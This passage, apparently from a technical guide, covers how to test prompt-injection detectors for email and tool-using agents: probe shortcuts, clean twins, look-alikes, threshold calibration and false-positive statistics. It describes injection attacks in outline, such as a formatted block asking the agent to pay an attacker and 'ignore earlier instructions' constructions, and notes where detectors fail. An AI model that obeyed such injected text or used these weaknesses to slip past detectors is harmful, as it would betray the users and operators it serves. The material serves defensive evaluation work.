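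*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) had given a similar warning in June about an agent that browses the web from screenshots and text. For attacks planted in text, the difference in length between a prompt and its clean version was enough on its own to separate the classes, because it was zero for every clean case and positive for every attack.

### Clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath then compared cases at the same moment of the same task. In the bill example, they are:

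- **Real attack.** The bill contains a formatted block, addressed to the agent and signed with the user's name, that asks for a payment to the attacker.
- **Plain-text attack.** The bill contains the same request without the formatting.
- **Clean twin.** The bill is unchanged.
- **Harmless look-alike.** The bill contains the same formatted block, but the message only says that a meeting has moved.
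- **Harmless instruction.** The bill contains an ordinary instruction to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

A good probe should flag only the first two. Probes trained the usual way flagged most of all five.

To correct this, they added a twin, a look-alike and a plain-text attack to the training data for each attack that used the formatted block. They also added every moment from runs without attacks. They included the plain-text attacks so that formatting alone could not predict the label. The additions enlarged the training set by only about a tenth. The researchers also replaced the usual training recipe with regularised logistic regression, which still produces a linear probe but penalises large weights.

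They tested six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters each. The probes had been trained on the same applications, but most of the user tasks were new. The figures are medians over the six models.

| Probe | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged | Plain-text attacks flagged | Successful attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe and data | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 79% |
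| New classifier, usual data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% | 91% |
| New classifier, matched data | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% | 95% |

The first four columns use the default threshold of 0.5. The last column counts only attacks that the agent obeyed, and its threshold is set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications.

The matched data greatly reduced false alarms. Detection rose from 79% to 95%, but most of that gain came from the new classifier, which reached 91% on the usual data. With only 48 to 163 successful attacks per model, the remaining gain was statistically clear for just one of the six models.

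The fall in flagged harmless instructions from 90% to 33% is especially encouraging because no probe's training data included such instructions. But a third is still high for an agent that reads office email. At the stricter 1% threshold, the new probe flagged 12% of these instructions and the usual probe 14%, so much of the difference may disappear in practice.

AgentDojo may also make detection too easy. Its attacker uses the same bank account throughout the banking tasks, and a probe could learn to recognise that account.

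### Which additions mattered

Kale and Vishwanath also added each kind of example separately, using the same classifier throughout.

| Added to the usual data | Twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% |
| Clean moments from other points in a task | 45% | 94% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% |
| Twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% |

Clean examples from the same moments as the attacks, or twins, cut false alarms by about three times as much as an equal number of other clean moments (second row). Removing both shortcuts required both kinds of example. A developer can get the twins by running the agent on the same tasks without planting an attack.

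Training the probe on look-alikes in some formats does not prevent false alarms in others. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two attack formats that had no look-alikes in the training data, the matched probe still flagged 49% of them, compared with 92% for the same classifier trained on the usual data. They recommend training on look-alikes in every known format, though an attacker could invent a new one.

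### Applications the probe has not seen

For the second test, they trained on two of AgentDojo's four applications and tested on the other two. The matched probe still raised few false alarms, flagging 6% of twins and 10% of look-alikes, compared with 70% and 94% for the usual probe. But at the default threshold it flagged only 58% of plain-text attacks, while the usual probe flagged 95%.

Part of the loss came from the threshold. The matched probe gave lower scores to everything in a new application, but it ranked plain-text attacks above their clean twins more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78. A lower threshold would therefore catch some of the plain-text attacks it missed. Results for formatted attacks depended on the agent's model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of twins, the matched probe caught 82% of formatted attacks on Gemma-4-31B, up from 30%, but 54% on one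 of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, down from 59%. Training on three applications instead of two made little difference.

Many of the missed attacks would have done no harm. For four of the six models, the agent followed a much smaller share of the attacks that the matched probe missed than of those it caught. On one Nemotron model, the agent followed 1% of the missed attacks and 25% of the caught ones.

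Training on look-alikes lowered detection here too. In new applications, a probe trained with clean runs but no look-alikes caught 97% of successful attacks, while one trained on the full mixture caught 82%. The first probe also flagged 65% of look-alikes, so the better choice depends on how often harmless text in the agent's inbox resembles an attack.

The same training data helped a much simpler detector, a classifier that Kale and Vishwanath trained on counts of words and word pairs in the latest tool output. In familiar applications, matched examples cut the share of look-alikes it flagged from 81% to 4%, and it distinguished attacks from their matched look-alikes at least as well as the probe did. It transferred poorly to new applications, where it caught 38% of successful attacks with the threshold carried over from the training applications. When they set the threshold on the new application's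 own traffic, it caught 87%.

### Layered checks and the price of a false alarm

In a layered system, where a fast filter sends only the outputs it flags to a slower second check, a false alarm costs one extra check instead of an output the agent needed. With b as the share of outputs that carry an attack, f as the filter's false-positive rate and d as its detection rate,

second checks per million outputs = 1,000,000 × ((1 − b) × f + b × d)

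Kale and Vishwanath assume that 1% of outputs contain an attack and that a check takes one second. The table gives the number of checks and the share of successful attacks that the filter sends on.

| Application and threshold | Usual probe | Matched probe |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, default threshold | 315,000 checks, 100% | 74,000 checks, 99% |
| Familiar, 1% of the training applications' normal outputs | 20,000 checks, 79% | 21,000 checks, 95% |
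| New, default threshold | 290,000 checks, 100% | 41,000 checks, 88% |
| New, 1% of the training applications' normal outputs | 60,000 checks, 80% | 37,000 checks, 82% |
| New, 1% of its own normal outputs | 23,000 checks, 87% | 21,000 checks, 74% |

At the default threshold in familiar applications, the usual probe needs about 88 hours of checking per million outputs, and the matched probe needs 21. If the checks run one after another, users would wait about nine seconds for them with the usual probe and two with the matched one during a task with 30 tool outputs.

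As the last row shows, the usual probe does better than the matched one when an operator can collect normal traffic from a new application and set the threshold on it. It caught 87% of successful attacks with about the same number of checks. A threshold that strict is above the scores of most clean twins, so the position shortcut does little harm. The advantage may not last if the traffic contains many instructions to people. Kale and Vishwanath project that if a quarter of normal outputs contained one, the usual probe would need 54,000 checks and the matched one 33,000. They calculated this from their test cases, not from real traffic.

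In practice, the second check misses some attacks, so the errors of the two stages combine. If the filter sends 95% of attacks to the second check, which recognises 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. The second check can't recover an attack that the filter missed, so the filter's threshold should be lower than it would be if the filter blocked text by itself.

Hashmi and colleagues measured how much the choice of threshold can matter. Their full system for email agents adds checks that compare the email with the user's request. At a loose threshold meant for review, one version flagged all 1,272 attacks in a set of agent scenarios from NVIDIA and 28% of the harmless texts in NotInject. At a strict threshold meant for blocking, the best version flagged 2.3% of the attacks and 2.1% of NotInject. GPT-4.1-mini, used as an LLM judge, flagged 75% of the attacks and 1.5% of NotInject. If the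 judge checked only the texts that the loose filter flagged, the pair would still catch 75% of the attacks and flag at most 1.5% of NotInject, and the judge would run on only 28% of NotInject. The NVIDIA set contains only attacks, so a filter that flagged everything in its format would also score 100%.

The second stage can also be the agent itself. When Dong and colleagues' probe gives a high score, their system starts the agent's reasoning with a short passage about the risk of injection, and the agent continues from there. On difficult AgentDojo settings, this cut attack success from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. A false alarm only adds some reasoning, and the agent keeps the tool output. But they trained the probe on the usual kind of data, so it may often trigger that reasoning on harmless outputs.

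## How to test a detector with hard benign examples

The choice of harmless texts can decide whether a detector passes a test. Kale and Vishwanath trained probes in the usual way, and these had a median AUROC of 0.99 in the standard evaluation. The median fell to 0.87 when the harmless texts differed from the injected ones only in the planted text.

Suppose a firm wants to test a detector for an email agent. The agent searches a user's inbox, reads messages and calendar entries, looks up invoices and sends replies. The detector scores every tool output, and the software drops any output that scores above the threshold. An average task needs ten outputs, and the firm will accept losing one task in 100 to false alarms. If the errors are independent, the detector can flag at most about 0.1% of harmless outputs. The firm should set this false-alarm rate first, because it determines how many texts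 the test needs.

The test should use text in exactly the form the detector will receive in service. If the agent's email tool returns a record with fields for sender, subject and body, the test set needs records with the same fields. Formatting alone can change the result. Liu found that PIGuard flagged 24.6% of passages from README files, the documentation pages of software projects, but 5.6% of the same passages without the markup.

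### Seven kinds of harmless text

Each kind of text in the table exposes a different shortcut.

| Kind of text | Example for the email agent | Shortcut it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | A random sample of what the agent's tools return | The style of the collections used in training |
| Trigger-word sentences | A colleague's note asking the user to ignore an earlier message | Single words that are common in attacks |
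| Security writing | A staff newsletter that explains phishing and prompt injection | The vocabulary of security |
| Instructions meant for people | A request to send the slides by Friday | Commands and requests in general |
| Clean tool outputs | An invoice record, or a confirmation that a message was sent | Field names, JSON and other machine formatting |
| Clean twins | The same inbox search at the same step of the same task, with no attack planted | The position in the task and the length of the text |
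| Harmless look-alikes | A notice that a meeting has moved, laid out like an attack | The formatting of attacks |

The firm can estimate how often the detector will interrupt real work only from the ordinary traffic, so it should draw that traffic at random from its own tool outputs. The other six kinds are stress tests that deliberately over-represent difficult text. A high false-positive rate on one of them shows a weakness, but not how often that weakness will matter.

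NotInject is a ready-made set of harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks, but it is public, and developers now train on it. Hashmi and colleagues, for example, trained on part of it. A firm testing a ready-made detector cannot always tell whether the developer did the same, but it can avoid the problem by collecting harmless messages from its own mail that contain such words.

Whatever the source, the team should pick texts without looking at any detector's scores. A set built from one detector's known false alarms would make that detector look worse than other detectors, because nobody had collected their false alarms. Shire and Kim chose their public examples by subject for this reason.

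The firm can use notices from its IT department and messages about past incidents as examples of security writing. It may also need to write some examples itself, because a small firm may have few real ones. It should report results for the real and invented examples separately, since a detector's rates on the two can differ widely, as ProtectAI's did on PIDS-Bench.

Instructions meant for people are probably the most important stress test for an email agent, because office mail is full of them. Kale and Vishwanath drew theirs from a pool of 80 sentences. A firm's real mail will be more varied, so the firm would do better to collect a few hundred from its own inboxes.

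Clean tool outputs provide benign examples that contain no prose, such as records and confirmations. The firm can collect them by replaying its agent's usual tool calls in a test mailbox that contains no injections, much as Liu did with benchmark tasks.

To make clean twins, the team runs each task with and without the attack and saves the tool output from the same step of each run. Some tasks will go differently on the second run, so the team has to check that the two conversations match up to that step. Kale and Vishwanath also dropped any test attack whose clean twin had appeared in the training data.

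Each harmless look-alike needs a version in every format that the test's attacks use. If the look-alikes come in only one format, a detector that has learned to treat another format as a sign of an attack will still pass.

The team can check whether the test is too easy by running a classifier that never reads the text. Kale and Vishwanath's position-and-length classifier, which nearly matched the probes in the standard evaluation, had an AUROC of only 0.65–0.75 against clean twins and 0.59–0.65 against look-alikes. A detector therefore has to do much better than 0.75 against the twins before its score is evidence that it recognises injections.

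### Why each kind needs its own rate

Suppose the detector flags 10 of 10,000 ordinary outputs and 90 of 300 instructions meant for people. The combined rate is 100 alarms in 10,300 texts, or about 1%. If the team had collected 20,000 ordinary outputs and the detector had flagged 20 of them, the combined rate would be about 0.5%. The detector is the same in both cases, but the combined rate changes with the mix of texts the team chose.

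Reporting the rates separately also lets the team check the test. If instructions meant for people make up 5% of the firm's mail and the detector flags 30% of them, as it did with the test sentences, they alone should cause alarms on 1.5% of ordinary outputs. The ordinary sample showed only 0.1%, so the test sentences must differ from the instructions in real mail. The team should look for more realistic ones before it rejects the detector.

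The rates can point to a remedy too, such as removing the field names for a detector that fails only on clean tool outputs.

### Labels and how to check them

An email's label depends on the user's request, so the team has to store a request with each text and label the two together. Real mail needs labelling, but clean twins and replayed outputs don't, because the team knows that nobody planted anything in them.

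One way to check hard benign examples is to have a second annotator label them blind, as Shire and Kim did with 200 texts. The annotators labeled each text as an injection, harmless text about security or AI, or ordinary harmless text. They agreed on 199, and their one disagreement about whether a text was harmless concerned a refusal message from a content-moderation system.

Agreement of 99.5% is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly all the texts were harmless and two careless annotators would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

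κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The first annotator marked three texts as not clearly harmless. If the second marked the same three and one more, then

p_e = 0.985 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.02 = 0.966

κ = (0.995 − 0.966) / (1 − 0.966) = 0.85

This matches the value that Shire and Kim report and counts as almost perfect agreement by the usual conventions. But it depends on only four unusual texts, and one more disagreement would have lowered it to roughly 0.75. The annotators agreed much less on whether a text was close to security topics, giving the same answer for 75.5% of the texts (κ = 0.53). Those judgements don't affect the false-positive rate, but they do affect how far the set can be called hard.

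Shire and Kim count the single disagreement as a label-error rate of 0.5%. This is probably too low, since the three texts that both annotators apparently rejected are also doubtful. Three or four doubtful texts in 200 suggest an error rate of about 2%, though with a sample this small it could be as high as 5%.

An error of that size would ruin a test with a false-alarm target of 0.1%. If 10,000 supposedly harmless emails included ten real attacks, a detector that met the target exactly and caught all ten would appear to raise false alarms at twice the target rate. At such low rates, people have to read every alarm. They should read the flagged texts mixed with unflagged ones, without knowing which is which, because annotators who know that the detector raised an alarm may be inclined to judge it correct. Both of Shire and Kim's annotators belonged to the project, and an outsider would have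 made the check stronger.

### Fixing the threshold before the test

The firm should split its ordinary traffic into one part for setting the threshold and another for the test. For a target false-positive rate α, it sets the threshold so that only a share α of the harmless texts in the first part score above it. It then freezes the detector and the threshold before scoring the second part. If it set the threshold on the test texts, the measured false-positive rate would equal the target by construction.

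*SearchInject* (2026), a study of planted pages in the search results that language models read, used separate sets of search queries to train a detector (655), set its threshold (154) and test it (300). On the 154 queries, the chosen threshold of about 0.974 caught 80.4% of the planted pages and flagged just under 0.5% of the clean results. *SearchInject* warns that this does not guarantee a false positive rate of 0.5% on new samples.

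The calibration texts should come from the application itself. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of using other texts. They studied jailbreak detectors, which have the same threshold problem as injection detectors. They set thresholds to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then ran the detectors on real chatbot messages. One detector, MTK, flagged between 12% and 27% of the harmless messages, depending on which language model it monitored. With only 200 prompts, chance could push the rate above 5%, but seldom above about 9%. Setting the thresholds on real messages instead brought the false-positive rates closer to the target and showed that the detectors missed many attacks of some kinds.

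A threshold also applies only to one trained copy of a detector. Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa five times from different random starting points and picked the best threshold for each copy on the same validation data. The five thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A firm that retrains its detector therefore has to set the threshold again, even if nothing else has changed.

For a target false-positive rate of 0.1%, the firm needs a lot of calibration text. With 1,000 outputs, the threshold would depend on the highest score alone. With 20,000, about 20 would score above the threshold, and the true false-positive rate would probably be between about 0.06% and 0.15%.

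Real traffic may also contain attacks. If one email in 1,000 carried an injection and those emails scored highest, they would account for all 20 texts above the threshold. The threshold would then be higher than the firm intended, and the detector would miss attacks it could have caught. Someone should read the few dozen highest-scoring texts and remove any attacks before the team calculates the threshold.

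Hard benign examples are unsuitable for setting a threshold because they are much harder to classify than ordinary mail. Hashmi and colleagues set their strict threshold on NotInject sentences, and their system then missed nearly all of NVIDIA's agent attacks. Setting a threshold for LLM judges poses a particular problem because they often give many texts the same score. If the threshold falls on a shared score, the judge may flag far more texts than intended, so Hashmi and colleagues raised theirs to just above that score.

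### PromptShield and very low false-positive rates

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue that a detector is useful only if it works at very low false-positive rates, because harmless traffic greatly outnumbers attacks. They doubt that any model provider would want a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. They therefore measured how many attacks each detector caught at false-positive rates of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%.

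Jacob and colleagues' benchmark divides the text that reaches a model into two categories. Chat messages come straight from a user, and the benchmark treats them all as harmless because users have little reason to attack themselves. Application prompts combine a developer's instruction with text from elsewhere, such as a document to summarise, and only these can contain injections. Most of the attacks add a new instruction to a harmless application prompt in one of four ways. The instruction may stand alone, follow a phrase telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, follow a fake answer to the original task, or follow both.

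They trained their own detectors on 20,000 texts and tested all the detectors on about 24,000 others. The training and test texts come from different public collections and use different phrases to introduce the attacks. The table gives the share of attacks caught at each false-positive rate.

| Detector | AUROC | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 8-billion-parameter Llama | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |
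| PromptShield, DeBERTa | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| PIGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 8.4% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

Prompt Guard 1 had a higher AUROC than PIGuard, but PIGuard caught more attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Jacob and colleagues saw the same pattern in detectors they trained. One based on FLAN-T5-large, a Google language model, had an AUROC of 0.985 and caught 55.6% of attacks at that rate, while a smaller version had an AUROC of 0.971 and caught 70.7%. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports that several other models also ranked attacks well overall but did badly under strict limits on false alarms.

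A detector may need an extreme threshold to keep false alarms low. At its default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard 1 caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless texts. At 0.999 it still flagged 1.8% of harmless texts, and it reached 1% only at 0.99988. The DeBERTa version of PromptShield scored zero at the strictest setting because no threshold below 1.0 brought its false alarms down to 0.05%.

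The gap between 65.3% and 9.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% probably overstates PromptShield's advantage on other data. Its training attacks use the same four constructions as the test attacks, while the competing detectors may never have trained on some of them. Jacob and colleagues also chose every threshold on the test set. They acknowledge that they should have used validation data and recommend that others do. And if about half the test texts were harmless, a false-positive rate of 0.05% means only six false positives, so the last column is very uncertain.

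Detection falls quickly as the allowed false positive rate gets lower. Even the best detector caught half as many attacks at a false positive rate of 0.05% as at 1%. The firm with the email agent has a target of 0.1%, so it can learn little from a detection rate measured at 1%.

### How many texts the test needs

Suppose the detector flags none of the n harmless texts in a test. If its true false-positive rate is f and the errors are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − f)^n. The largest f that is still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 5%:

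(1 − f)^n = 0.05

f ≈ 3 / n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small f, ln(1 − f) is about −f. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people but warns that finding no cases does not show that a drug is safe.

NotInject has 339 sentences, so if a detector flags none of them, the result shows only that its false alarm rate on such sentences is under 0.9%. To show that the rate is under 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 texts with no false alarms, or more texts if there are any.

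| False alarms in the test | Upper limit with 339 texts | Texts needed to show a rate under 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.4% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 1.9% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10,500 |

Horizon-Labs flagged none of Liu's 339 clean AgentDojo outputs but 0.7% of the 1,533 from τ-bench. The first result did not mean that the detector's false-positive rate was zero, but 0.7% is within the rule's limit.

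The rule of three applies to each kind of text separately, just as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies it to age and gender groups in drug trials. For example, LLaDA-Guard raised no false alarms on any of NotInject's three groups of 113 sentences, but this shows only that its false alarm rate is under 2.7% for each group, with 95% confidence.

A test of 3,000 texts is also hard to pass. A detector with a true rate of 0.03%, well within the firm's target, would have a 59% chance of flagging at least one text and failing. With 10,000 texts, the firm could allow up to four false alarms and still conclude that the rate is under 0.1%, and the same detector would pass about 82% of the time.

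The stress tests can be much smaller because they are meant to find large weaknesses. With 300 texts and a false-positive rate of 10%, the margin of error is about three percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a detector that flags 10% of instructions meant for people from one that flags 30%.

All of this assumes that the texts are independent, and tool outputs often aren't. A thousand confirmations that differ only in the date are close to a single test case, so the firm should count distinct templates and senders instead of messages. It can also calculate the margin of error with the bootstrap, as Liu did for the share of tasks blocked. This method draws many random samples of whole tasks from the test results and measures how much the rate varies among them.

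If the firm trains its own detector, variation between training runs adds more uncertainty. Resampling the public hard benign texts gave an interval of 28.8% to 34.2% for the share that Shire and Kim's DeBERTa flagged. But that share had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points across the five training runs, so a single retrained copy could easily fall outside the interval.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

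Developers usually mix all their data, set aside a random part for testing and train on the rest. The test texts then come from the same sources as the training texts. Fomin measured how much this flatters a detector by using leave-one-dataset-out testing. The method works as follows:

1. Choose one dataset and remove it completely.
2. Train the detector on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset that was left out.
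4. Repeat until every dataset has been left out once.

Fomin tested the probe on Llama 3.1 8B by leaving out whole datasets, after merging two of the 18 that share a system prompt. The AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 under the usual random split and 0.997 on the test sets that six of the datasets provide. For the three other language models in the main comparison, leaving out whole datasets lowered the AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

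One explanation is that the probe partly learns where a text came from. Fomin trained another classifier to name the source dataset from the model's internal activity, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless texts, so recognising the source is enough to label their texts correctly. The accuracy gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of text, so this is not the whole explanation.

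The result for Enron, a collection of real business emails, is the most relevant to an email agent. All of Fomin's Enron texts are harmless, so the error rate is the false-positive rate. The probe flagged 0.8% of the test emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. The two rates come from different samples of Enron. Both use the default threshold, and a threshold set on email traffic would remove some of the false alarms. But the firm's own mail is not in any public training set, so 17.4% is the better guide to what an unadjusted detector would do with it.

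Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the whole gap. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Part of the gap may also come from calculating the AUROC on pooled scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may differ. Leaving one dataset out can also be too lenient a test, because the training data may still include a very similar dataset that was collected in the same way.

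If the firm trains its own detector on five sources, it has to train five extra copies, each leaving out a different source. This takes minutes for a linear probe but could take much longer for a large fine-tuned model. The firm can't leave sources out of a ready-made detector's training, but it can test the detector on its own unpublished mail, which the detector hasn't been trained on. If the developer's training data is public, the firm can also search it for any benchmark it plans to use.

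Smaller leaks between training and test data matter too. Shire and Kim put every paraphrase of a text in the same split as the original. For email, this means keeping each thread in one split, and doing the same for all messages made from one template.

Attacks also change over time. Hashmi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which submissions to Microsoft's email challenge would make the assistant call a tool. Its F1 score was 0.527 on a random split, but only 0.077 when they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second. Predicting whether an attack will work is harder than detecting one, so these scores are weak evidence about detectors in general, but the drop is still a good reason to test on attacks newer than the training data.

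### What to report

Because attackers adapt to the detector they face, detection rates measured on a fixed set of attacks are upper bounds. With that stated, a report on the email agent's detector should give:

- the number of texts, the number flagged and the upper 95% limit for each of the seven kinds of harmless text
- the target false-positive rate, the threshold, and the source and date of the traffic used to set it
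- the false-positive rate at that threshold on separate traffic from the same application
- the detection rate at that threshold for each kind of attack, and for the attacks that the agent actually obeyed
- the AUROC against clean twins, next to that of a classifier that uses only position and length
- the number of texts that two people labelled independently, with their agreement and κ
- the results with each training source left out, or for a ready-made detector, any known overlap between its training data and the test
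- the share of ordinary user tasks that false alarms would block
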